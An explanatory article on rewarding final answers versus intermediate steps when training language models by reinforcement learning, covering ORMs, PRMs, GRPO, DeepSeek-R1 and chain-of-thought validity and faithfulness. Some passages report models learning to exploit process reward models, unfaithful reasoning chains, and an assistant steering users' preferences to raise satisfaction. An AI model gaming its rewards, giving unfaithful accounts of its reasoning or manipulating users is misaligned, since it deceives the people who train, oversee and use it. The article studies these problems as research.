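# Rewarding intermediate reasoning steps in language model training and its effect on chain of thought

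## Chains of thought, steps and rewards

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its answer. On a maths problem, it might be a few lines of calculation. Developers can train a model to write better chains by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can depend on the final answer, the steps, or both. That choice affects how often the model is right. It may also affect whether the steps are sound, and whether a reader can trust them as an account of how the model got its answer.

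Suppose a school has 4 rows of 6 desks, loses 3, and shares the rest equally among 3 rooms. How many desks does each room get? A sound chain is 4 × 6 = 24, then 24 − 3 = 21, then 21 ÷ 3 = 7.

### How a model writes a chain

A language model takes in text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. To get a chain, software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back in and draws again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Write $x$ for the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the chain and the answer. The probability of the whole output $y$ is then a product:

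$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the draw is random, the same question can yield many chains. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. When it is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Researchers call one sampled completion a rollout, whether it starts from the question or from a partial chain.

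Each line a language model writes becomes input for the next, which helps it solve problems. In a February 2025 example from Hanada's *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), ChatGPT priced an orange at 5 dollars when told to leave out the reasoning, and at 6 dollars, the right answer, when told to explain. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that written steps help because one pass through the model performs a fixed amount of computation, and a problem may need more. Writing steps lets the model store a partial result and continue from it for as long as the problem requires.

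Writing out a solution before answering can make a model much more accurate. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. The model solved 20.6% of test problems when it wrote out a solution first and 5.2% when it gave the answer directly. Extra computation alone does not seem to explain such gains. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and it did about as well as with no chain at all. Putting the chain after the answer did not help either. So, at least for the models of 2022, both the content of the chain and its position mattered.

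### What a reward can look at

Suppose a model solves the desk problem like this: 4 × 6 = 25, then 25 − 3 = 21, then 21 ÷ 3 = 7. The first result is one too high and the second step subtracts one too many, so the errors cancel and the final answer is right.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or output, so this solution earns 1, as the sound one does. A process reward scores individual steps of the chain, so researchers must decide what counts as a step, usually a line, a sentence or a calculation. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) split solutions at line breaks, after fine-tuning their model to lay out solutions that way. Such rules are convenient but a little arbitrary. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that a model's layout depends on its training data, so one model's "step" may contain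 far more reasoning than another's.

The correctness labels for the flawed solution are 0, 0, 1 if each step contains one calculation and each calculation is judged by itself. Other conventions give different labels. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake, and counted that step and all later steps as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues gave their reward models labels only up to the first incorrect step.

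| Step | Judged by itself | Steps so far correct? (Uesato and colleagues) | Labels up to the first error (Lightman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 − 3 = 21 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 21 ÷ 3 = 7 | 1 | 0 | none |

All three columns are defensible, because the last line is correct arithmetic but uses an unjustified number. Stopping at the first error saves labour, since the annotator only has to find one mistake. It also keeps the comparison with outcome rewards simple, because the step labels add only the location of the error. But a model trained on one column would learn to score the last line differently from a model trained on another, so it matters which convention an experiment used.

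A verifier is any program or model that checks an answer, a step or a whole argument. For the desk problem, it could be a program that checks whether the solution ends with a 7. Cobbe and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for a model trained to do the checking. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained the verifier to predict the mark. This kind of verifier is an outcome reward model (ORM), a trained model that gives a whole solution one score. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. The ORM's weakness is that it is trained on these solutions as good examples, which would include the flawed desk solution.

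A process reward model (PRM) is a trained model that gives each step a score. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step $t$ in its common form as

$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big)$$

where $s_{1:t}$ are the steps up to and including $t$, $f_\theta$ is the model (with parameters of its own), and $\sigma$ squeezes the model's output into the range between 0 and 1. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores together, which gives an estimate of the probability that every step is correct. If a PRM gave the flawed desk solution 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, the product would be 0.003. Three scores of 0.98 for the sound solution would multiply to about 0.94.

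In practice ORMs, like PRMs, can make predictions partway through a solution. Uesato and colleagues' ORM makes one after every step, and Cobbe and colleagues' verifier makes one after every token. ORMs and PRMs differ in their training labels. An ORM learns from whether the finished solution got the right answer, and a PRM, in the original sense, learns from whether the steps themselves are correct.

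### How a reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward of the outputs that a model samples. In the notation of *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), that average is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D,\; o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\,[\,r(o,a)\,]$$

where $q$ is a question from the training set $D$, $a$ its reference answer, $o$ an output that the model samples for it, and $r$ the reward. The usual tools are policy gradient methods, which follow the slope of this quantity:

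$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(o,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\,]$$

Training samples several chains, finds the small parameter change that would make each one more likely, and applies that change in proportion to the chain's reward. Most methods first subtract a baseline from the reward, so that below-average chains become less likely. GRPO, a common method in this field, uses the average reward of the solutions sampled for the same question as its baseline. Suppose the model samples four chains for the desk problem and three reach the correct answer, 7. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and their average is 0.75. Before rescaling, the three right answers score +0.25 each and the wrong one scores −0.75.

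Suppose one of those three is the flawed solution. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the update acts on each token of the chain separately. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* that methods of this kind typically give every token the same weight. The update therefore favours "4 × 6 = 25" along with the correct answer, 7. Working out which steps deserve the credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment, and an outcome reward does it only on average, over many chains. Most chains that begin with 25 desks will go on to 22, which does not divide by 3, and will lose the reward, so an outcome reward discourages a mistake roughly to the extent that it leads to wrong answers.

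When an automatic check supplies the reward, the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open models, introduced the term. Earlier practice had trained a reward model on human preferences between outputs; RLVR puts a verification function $v$ in its place and maximises the average of

$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

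The second term measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalised. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists exact matching of maths answers, unit tests for code and validators for output format as typical checks. Such checks usually apply to the finished output, so most RLVR uses outcome rewards.

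### Validity, coherence and faithfulness

The flawed desk solution has a right answer but bad working. "Bad working" can mean several things, and a training method may improve one of them without changing another.

A chain is valid if each step is true and follows from the question and the steps before it. It is coherent if the steps fit together without contradictions, gaps or irrelevant detours. For example, the chain 4 × 6 = 24, 21 ÷ 3 = 7 is valid because both steps are true and the 21 follows from the question, but it is incoherent because it doesn't show where the 21 came from. The chain 4 × 6 = 27, 27 − 3 = 24, 24 ÷ 3 = 8 is invalid because 4 × 6 is not 27, but it is coherent because each step after the first uses the previous result.

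Lee and Hockenmaier make much the same distinction, and add that coherence is the more subjective property, since two annotation projects differed on whether a trivial step such as "A part of something is present in that something" was necessary. Samineni and colleagues use the word differently, calling a chain coherent if it contains no local errors, such as a false premise or an arithmetic mistake. By their definition, every valid chain is coherent, the two-line chain above is coherent only if the judge thinks the missing subtraction is unnecessary, and 4 × 6 = 27 counts against coherence. Coherence scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

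A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose the prompt mentions that each room ended up with 7 desks, and the model takes the 7 from there while writing out the sound three-line solution. The chain is valid and coherent but unfaithful. If the model instead relies on its own line 4 × 6 = 27 and follows it to 8, the chain is faithful but invalid. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. If someone edits the 27 to 24, lets the model continue, and the answer changes to 7, the model was probably using its chain. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same idea in terms of the path information takes. In a faithful case, information passes from the prompt to the chain to the answer, and in an unfaithful one, some of it passes directly from the prompt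 to the answer.

Reading a chain of thought closely cannot show whether it is faithful, because an unfaithful explanation can still be convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls this convincing quality plausibility, and warns that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case. However, Lee and Hockenmaier found that "faithfulness" most often means logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to validity.

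How often right answers come with invalid chains depends heavily on the problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which a 137-billion-parameter model had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and found that two had done so by coincidence. Lee and Hockenmaier cite figures from a benchmark called ProcessBench in which the share reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. Different models wrote these chains and different people judged them, so the size of the gap is rough, but its direction makes sense because hard problems leave more room for error.

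Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured whether chains were valid without relying on human judgement. They used iGSM, a collection of synthetic word problems for which a program has a record of every quantity and what it depends on, so it can check a chain line by line. They trained a small model (124 million parameters) only on valid chains, for problems of up to 15 operations. On the hardest test problems, with 23 operations, the model answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of those correct answers had an invalid chain. More than half of the invalid chains passed every check on syntax and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. In one example, a step uses the number of manatees instead of the number of a manatee's salivary glands, but the total is still right because both numbers are 21.

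They also trained a model on chains that belonged to entirely different problems. It never wrote a valid chain, yet it answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. Most of those correct answers were on short problems. On problems with fifteen operations it got 20% right, not far above the score of about 15% from always answering zero. None of these models was trained with reinforcement learning. Puduppully and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and an invalid chain does not show what the network computed internally.

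### From prompts to training

*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) recounts that researchers had taught models to write intermediate computations on "scratchpads" before the term "chain of thought" became common. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that prompting alone could elicit this kind of reasoning. With eight worked examples before each question, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored higher on GSM8K than the fine-tuned GPT-3 and verifier of Cobbe and colleagues. Later that year other researchers found that the words "Let's think step by step" could elicit a chain without any examples, and a method called STaR fine-tuned models on their own chains that had reached the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues had trained their 2021 verifier on final answers. Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 also used human labels on individual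 steps, to compare the two kinds of supervision. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers, and in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method for a similar model, DeepSeek-R1. The best-known published methods from this later period reward mainly the outcome and do not score the steps.

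## Choosing between rewards for answers and rewards for steps

Grading an answer usually takes much less work than grading the steps, because a program can often check the answer but a person has to read the steps. Uesato and colleagues counted one to four tokens of supervision per question for training on final answers, and hundreds for training on full human solutions. The difference is larger in harder subjects, where the annotators have to be experts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects expert-annotated solutions in fields such as medicine and science, and describes accurate error labels for long solutions as expensive and slow to produce.

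Step labels cost more but give more precise feedback. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time. The trainer learns very little (about 0.07 bits) from finding out that one more solution is wrong, because nearly all of them are. Finding out that the first error is in line 6 is more useful, because it also means the first five lines were fine. Lightman and colleagues believe this is why step labels worked well in their experiments.

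Step scores are easier to game than answer checks. When a program compares the final answer with a known one, a model has few ways to get credit for a wrong answer. A process reward model (PRM), which scores the steps, makes mistakes that a model can learn to exploit during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes a way to combine step scores with answer checks, both describe a trade-off between outcome rewards, which are sparse, and process rewards, which are denser but easier to exploit.

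Outcome rewards, on the other hand, give full credit to solutions like the flawed desk one, and these can be common. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 146 competition problems to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning sound in only 39.7% of cases. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 answers right, none with sound reasoning. The students graded strictly, counting guessing from a pattern as an error. Guo and colleagues had no step-trained model for comparison, so their results don't show that outcome rewards caused the flawed reasoning.

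### A tie on answers and a gap in reasoning

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison on a natural language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. For the outcome-based version, they prompted the model with five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions to each training problem, fine-tuned the model on the solutions with right answers, and then repeated the sampling and fine-tuning. For the most process-based version, they fine-tuned the model on GSM8K's human-written solutions. The model learns to imitate good steps this way but doesn't earn a score for them, so this isn't strictly a step reward.

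Uesato and colleagues also trained an ORM and a PRM. The PRM learned from 9,856 human step labels on 1,560 solutions. At test time each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. They then measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a right answer contained at least one wrong step. For the second measure, people read 200 solutions with right answers from each model.

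| Training | How the solution was picked | Final-answer error | Reasoning error among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer rewards | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer rewards | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| ORM scores as rewards | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
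| Imitation, then ORM scores as rewards | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then PRM scores as rewards | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With a majority vote, final-answer rewards and imitation had similar answer error rates (23.5% and 22.3%), but their reasoning error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%. The reasoning figures are noisy, ranging from 7.9% to 31.7% for final-answer rewards and from 4.8% to 18.0% for imitation, depending on whether both raters or only one had to find a mistake. Still, the same gap appears when the ORM picks the solution.

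The tie makes sense because a wrong step in grade-school maths usually makes the answer wrong, so an outcome reward discourages most wrong steps too. The final-answer error doesn't count wrong steps that still lead to a correct answer. In one example, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model works out six masks a day, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", and correctly answers that he needs 12 masks for two days. A model that imitates human solutions rarely trains on lines like that.

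The ORM's results are more surprising. It was trained only on final answers, yet using its scores as rewards reduced reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with labels based on the final answer, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the ORM than working out the final answer internally. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar theoretical argument for verifiers that write out their thinking. If such a verifier predicts outcomes accurately, and outcomes depend closely on which steps are correct, its written thoughts must contain information about the steps. The argument fails if the verifier can predict the outcome from superficial features, or if wrong steps often lead to right answers.

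This experiment is weaker evidence for human step labels than it first appears. The ORM and the PRM did about equally well, both at picking solutions and as a source of rewards. The PRM also started from the ORM's parameters and learned from few human labels, so the comparison was a weak test of those labels. It is clearer that checking only the final answer left more bad reasoning than either imitation or a learned checker did.

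### Picking the best of many solutions

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about eighty times as many step labels. Their solver was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human preferences, and the problems came from MATH, a set of competition-level questions.

Annotators read the solver's solutions and marked each line positive, negative or neutral. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one method. A PRM learns little from obvious mistakes, so the researchers mainly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current PRM. They retrained the PRM between rounds to find new wrong solutions that it scored highly. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000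 problems.

Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models with best-of-N selection. The solver generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, the reward model picked the one it scored highest, and a program checked the final answer. The PRM's picks were correct on 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the PRM's gain over outcome supervision at about 8%. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

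This wasn't a fair comparison of the labels, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger, while the PRM's was full of convincing mistakes. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, controlled comparison in which the large PRM stood in for the human annotators. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

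- a label for each step up to the first error, from the large PRM
- one label for the whole solution, positive only if the large PRM accepted every step
- one label for the whole solution, from a check of the final answer

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large process reward model (PRM) gave better results than final-answer checks, presumably because the large PRM rejected many solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Step labels did better than the large PRM's whole-solution labels because they mark where the error is.

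Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues found that step and outcome labels worked about equally well. In the controlled comparison, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step labels did better when both were plentiful.

However, Lightman and colleagues kept the solver fixed rather than training it by reinforcement learning, and tested only how well a reward model could choose among its finished solutions. That is easier than supplying the reward for training, because a solver in training may learn to write steps that the PRM wrongly scores highly. Even with a fixed solver, the ORM did slightly worse on the easiest problems as the pool of solutions grew, because the pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly. The 78.2% figure also counts only correct final answers, so it doesn't show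 how many of the chosen solutions were valid.

### What has changed since 2023

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest as measures of what models can do. They left open whether step rewards would also work better than outcome rewards for training a strong solver. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B showed that outcome rewards could produce strong reasoning models without step rewards. DeepSeek's researchers reported dropping step rewards because steps were hard to define and judge and PRMs could be gamed. Lightman and colleagues had hoped that the better performance of process supervision would encourage developers to adopt it. The best-known published methods don't use it, although the result about choosing among solutions still stands.

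Better models still make mistakes on the way to right answers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step, including false steps that had no effect on the answer.

Some recent experiments mix the two rewards. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training on outcomes alone made a model worse at abductive reasoning (inferring a likely explanation from observations) than it was before. Giving 20% of the weight to a reward for matching the correct steps reversed the decline. But *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a comparison on small models, reports that step feedback can make training unstable and chains needlessly long.

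### Are outcome rewards inherently harder to learn from?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain assumptions, a model doesn't need far more chains to learn from an outcome reward than from rewards for steps, even though an outcome reward gives less feedback per chain.

They describe a chain as $H$ steps. At step $h$ the model is in a state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$ and earns a reward $r^*(s_h, a_h)$. Under process supervision the learner observes every reward. Under outcome supervision it observes only their sum:

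$$R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^*(s_h, a_h)$$

The learner works from a fixed collection of $n$ chains that an earlier policy, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, has already produced. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here it is the model.) The learner looks for step rewards $\hat r$ whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible, then uses them as if they were real step labels. Write $J(\pi)$ for the true average reward of a new policy $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ for the estimate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

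$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The coverage term $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures how well the old data represent the new policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy reaches a given state and takes a given action, and how often the old policy does. Standard methods that use step rewards also depend on this ratio, so outcome supervision increases the data needed by at most a factor polynomial in $H$. The increase can still be large. If coverage stays the same and chains become ten times longer, keeping the bound constant takes a thousand times as many chains.

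Errors in the fitted rewards could cancel. If the reward is 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on another, the total is still right. But suppose two openings, A and B, lead to the same state, and two endings, C and D, can follow from it. If the totals for AC, BC and AD are right, the errors on A and B must be equal, because each cancels the error on C. The error on D cancels the error on A, so it also cancels the error on B, and the total for BD is right too.

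This works because different chains pass through the same state. For a language model, the state is normally all the text so far, so chains that start differently never reach the same state later. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a related training method, that $C_{\text{sa}}$ then becomes essentially a ratio for whole chains. Suppose the old policy chooses evenly between two options at each of 20 steps, and the new one always takes the first. The ratio is 2 if the state doesn't record earlier choices, but $2^{20}$, or about a million, if it does. The theorem still holds with the larger ratio, but its guarantee is too weak to be much use.

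One way round this is to define the state by its content, so that "21 desks remain" counts as the same state however the model words it. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, does so and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Suppose each later step shrinks the detectable difference between a good and a bad earlier step by a factor $\eta$ below 1. If the original difference has strength $\Delta^2$, then $n$ outcomes can reveal the quality of steps up to roughly

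$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps before the end. With 10,000 samples and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$, this is about 47 steps for $\eta = 0.85$ and 72 for $\eta = 0.90$. Judging earlier steps takes exponentially more data. Sampling many solutions to the same question, as GRPO does, gives limited relief because their outcomes are correlated. At a correlation of 0.2, no number of samples is worth more than five independent ones.

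Emadi notes that the result of Jia and colleagues doesn't apply here, because coverage gets exponentially worse as chains grow longer. How much this matters in practice depends on $\eta$. In simple arithmetic, an early mistake usually makes the answer wrong, so $\eta$ should be close to 1 and outcomes should remain informative. A model that often notices and corrects its mistakes would have a lower $\eta$, since its early errors would affect the outcome less.

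Jia and colleagues also assume a fixed dataset, whereas developers usually train reasoning models on fresh samples. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a learner that gathers its own data. They again find that outcome rewards are almost as good as step rewards if coverage is good. But they also construct a two-step problem in which the data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the reward function under outcome rewards, and only roughly quadratically under step rewards. Outcome rewards can therefore be inadequate even when the chain is short.

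Step rewards fitted to such totals also have a limit that more data can't fix. The sound and flawed desk solutions earn the same total, so the fitting gives no basis for favoring the sound one. The theorem of Jia and colleagues concerns how efficiently a model can learn to earn the outcome reward. It helps explain why Uesato and colleagues found a tie on final answers, but it has no bearing on the gap they found in reasoning.

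### When to use which

Outcome rewards are the natural choice when a reliable check that is easy to run covers everything the developer cares about. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a program can measure a layout's area and power consumption, but only an expert could judge the individual design decisions. Outcome rewards also suit competition maths with numerical answers if nobody needs the working.

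Step rewards, or at least a learned checker, are more attractive when people will rely on the reasoning, as when a pupil needs a correct explanation as well as a correct answer. They are also more attractive for long chains, particularly if later steps tend to hide earlier mistakes. But a developer who wants fully valid chains must combine the step scores carefully. Emadi points out that a model that gets each step right 99% of the time averages 99 points on a 100-step chain, yet only about 37% of its chains are free of errors.

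The case for step rewards is also stronger when bad behaviour can produce good outcomes. An assistant rewarded for overall user satisfaction may learn to steer people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues argue that rewarding each action on its own merits removes this incentive, because later changes in the user's preferences don't affect the reward. This only works if the evaluator can recognise a good action, which is hard in the same fields where outcomes are hard to check. Recchia and colleagues consider it an open question whether process supervision's success in maths will carry over to fields such as medicine and law, where reasoning is less orderly and experts may disagree about what counts as an error.

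## Training with a verifier and no step labels

A model can learn to write better reasoning steps even when the steps aren't scored. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which only requires checking each final answer.

### One GRPO update

The model first samples a group of $G$ solutions to a question. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives solution $i$ a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The training software then works out each solution's advantage, meaning its reward relative to the rest of the group:

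$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The mean is the baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard questions on a similar scale. Suppose the model samples four solutions to the desk problem and two are right. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right solution gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

| Solution | Reward | Advantage |
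|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 3 = 21, 21 ÷ 3 = 7 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 × 6 = 25, 25 − 3 = 21, 21 ÷ 3 = 7 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 3 = 21, 21 ÷ 3 = 8 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 × 6 = 25, 25 − 3 = 22, 22 ÷ 3 = 7.33 | 0 | −1 |

The update raises the probability of every token in the top two rows and lowers the probability of every token in the bottom two. The lines "4 × 6 = 24" and "4 × 6 = 25" each appear once in the top two rows and once in the bottom two, so the increases and decreases cancel. This group therefore gives the model no signal about which version of the first step is correct, and a difference between them emerges only over many groups.

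GRPO gives rare results the most weight. If a share $p$ of the solutions in a group is right, each right solution gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If only one solution in a group of 16 is right, it gets about +3.9 and each wrong one gets about −0.26. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

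The full objective in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, adds two safeguards:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]\Big)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of solution $i$ under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The two models differ because DeepSeek made 16 updates from each batch of 8,192 sampled solutions. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a good solution's probability further once the ratio passes a limit. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model.

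Unlike GRPO, the older method PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partial solution. These predictions could give different tokens different credit, but DeepSeek's researchers point out that they are especially hard to make for long chains, because the first model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

### How steps improve without scores

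Valid chains reach right answers more often than invalid ones, so rewarding right answers favours valid chains on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalise this observation as a theorem about GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They call a chain correct if it is logically accurate and complete, which is slightly stricter than valid.

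Let $c$ be the share of sampled chains that are correct in this sense. Let $a$ be the chance that a correct chain ends in the right answer, and $b$ the chance that an incorrect chain does. The average reward is then $\mu = ca + (1-c)b$. For a large group with reward standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected advantages are

$$\text{correct chains: } \frac{(1-c)(a-b)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{incorrect chains: } \frac{-c\,(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

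If $a$ is greater than $b$, correct chains have a positive expected advantage and incorrect ones a negative one. Suppose that 30% of chains are correct, and that correct chains succeed 90% of the time and incorrect ones 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so the average advantage is about +1.00 for correct chains and −0.43 for incorrect ones.

The same algebra applies to any feature of a chain that makes a right answer more likely. Starting with "4 × 6 = 24" is such a feature, so that step becomes more common even though nothing checks it. Wen and colleagues also apply the argument to length. They argue that training makes chains longer because long chains reach the right answer more often on average, and they suspect that this is why models overthink simple problems.

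### Where the argument fails

The theorem concerns the average over all incorrect chains, and some incorrect chains get a high advantage. In the example above, an incorrect chain that reaches the right answer gets +1.20, the same as a correct chain with that answer. An answer check therefore doesn't penalize errors that reliably cancel or false steps that have no effect on the answer.

Training also favours valid reasoning less strongly when guessing is easy. If incorrect chains in the example succeeded 85% of the time rather than 20%, the average advantage of correct chains would fall from 1.00 to 0.10. DeepSeek's training data for R1 included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, where a blind guess succeeds between 12.5% and 25% of the time. A model that can eliminate some options by superficial cues would guess correctly more often.

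Training can also reinforce bad reasoning when the model almost never writes a valid chain for a question. The group then contains only invalid chains, and the update favours those that reach the right answer by chance. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this risk for a model that starts with misleading habits that happen to produce right answers. They suggest fine-tuning such a model on good reasoning first.

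In their own experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with a variant of GRPO and used a smaller model to judge the chains. Among solutions with right answers, the share with correct chains began rising in the first steps of training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. Answers also improved faster than chains on harder questions.

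### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek tested answer-based training at a much larger scale. Its researchers used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on example solutions because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried.

The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer or code that passed its tests, and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions.

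On AIME 2024, an American math competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over 16 solutions raised it to 86.7%. The average chain of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began using "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

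*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the growth in length to the model's own adaptation, but the training settings also mattered. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Settings also affected length in *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in which a team from Renmin University and the Chinese company Ant Group applied answer-based training to a model with a trillion parameters. At first the team summed the updates over all tokens without dividing by solution length, so long correct solutions counted for more. The chains became excessively long, with redundant steps and circular logic.

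To shorten the model's chains of thought, Tang and colleagues sampled several solutions per question, kept the shortest correct one and had the model remove passages it classified as redundant. They fine-tuned the original base model on these shortened solutions, then resumed reinforcement learning, dividing each solution's update by the solution's length. A longer chain is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning unless the training method is known.

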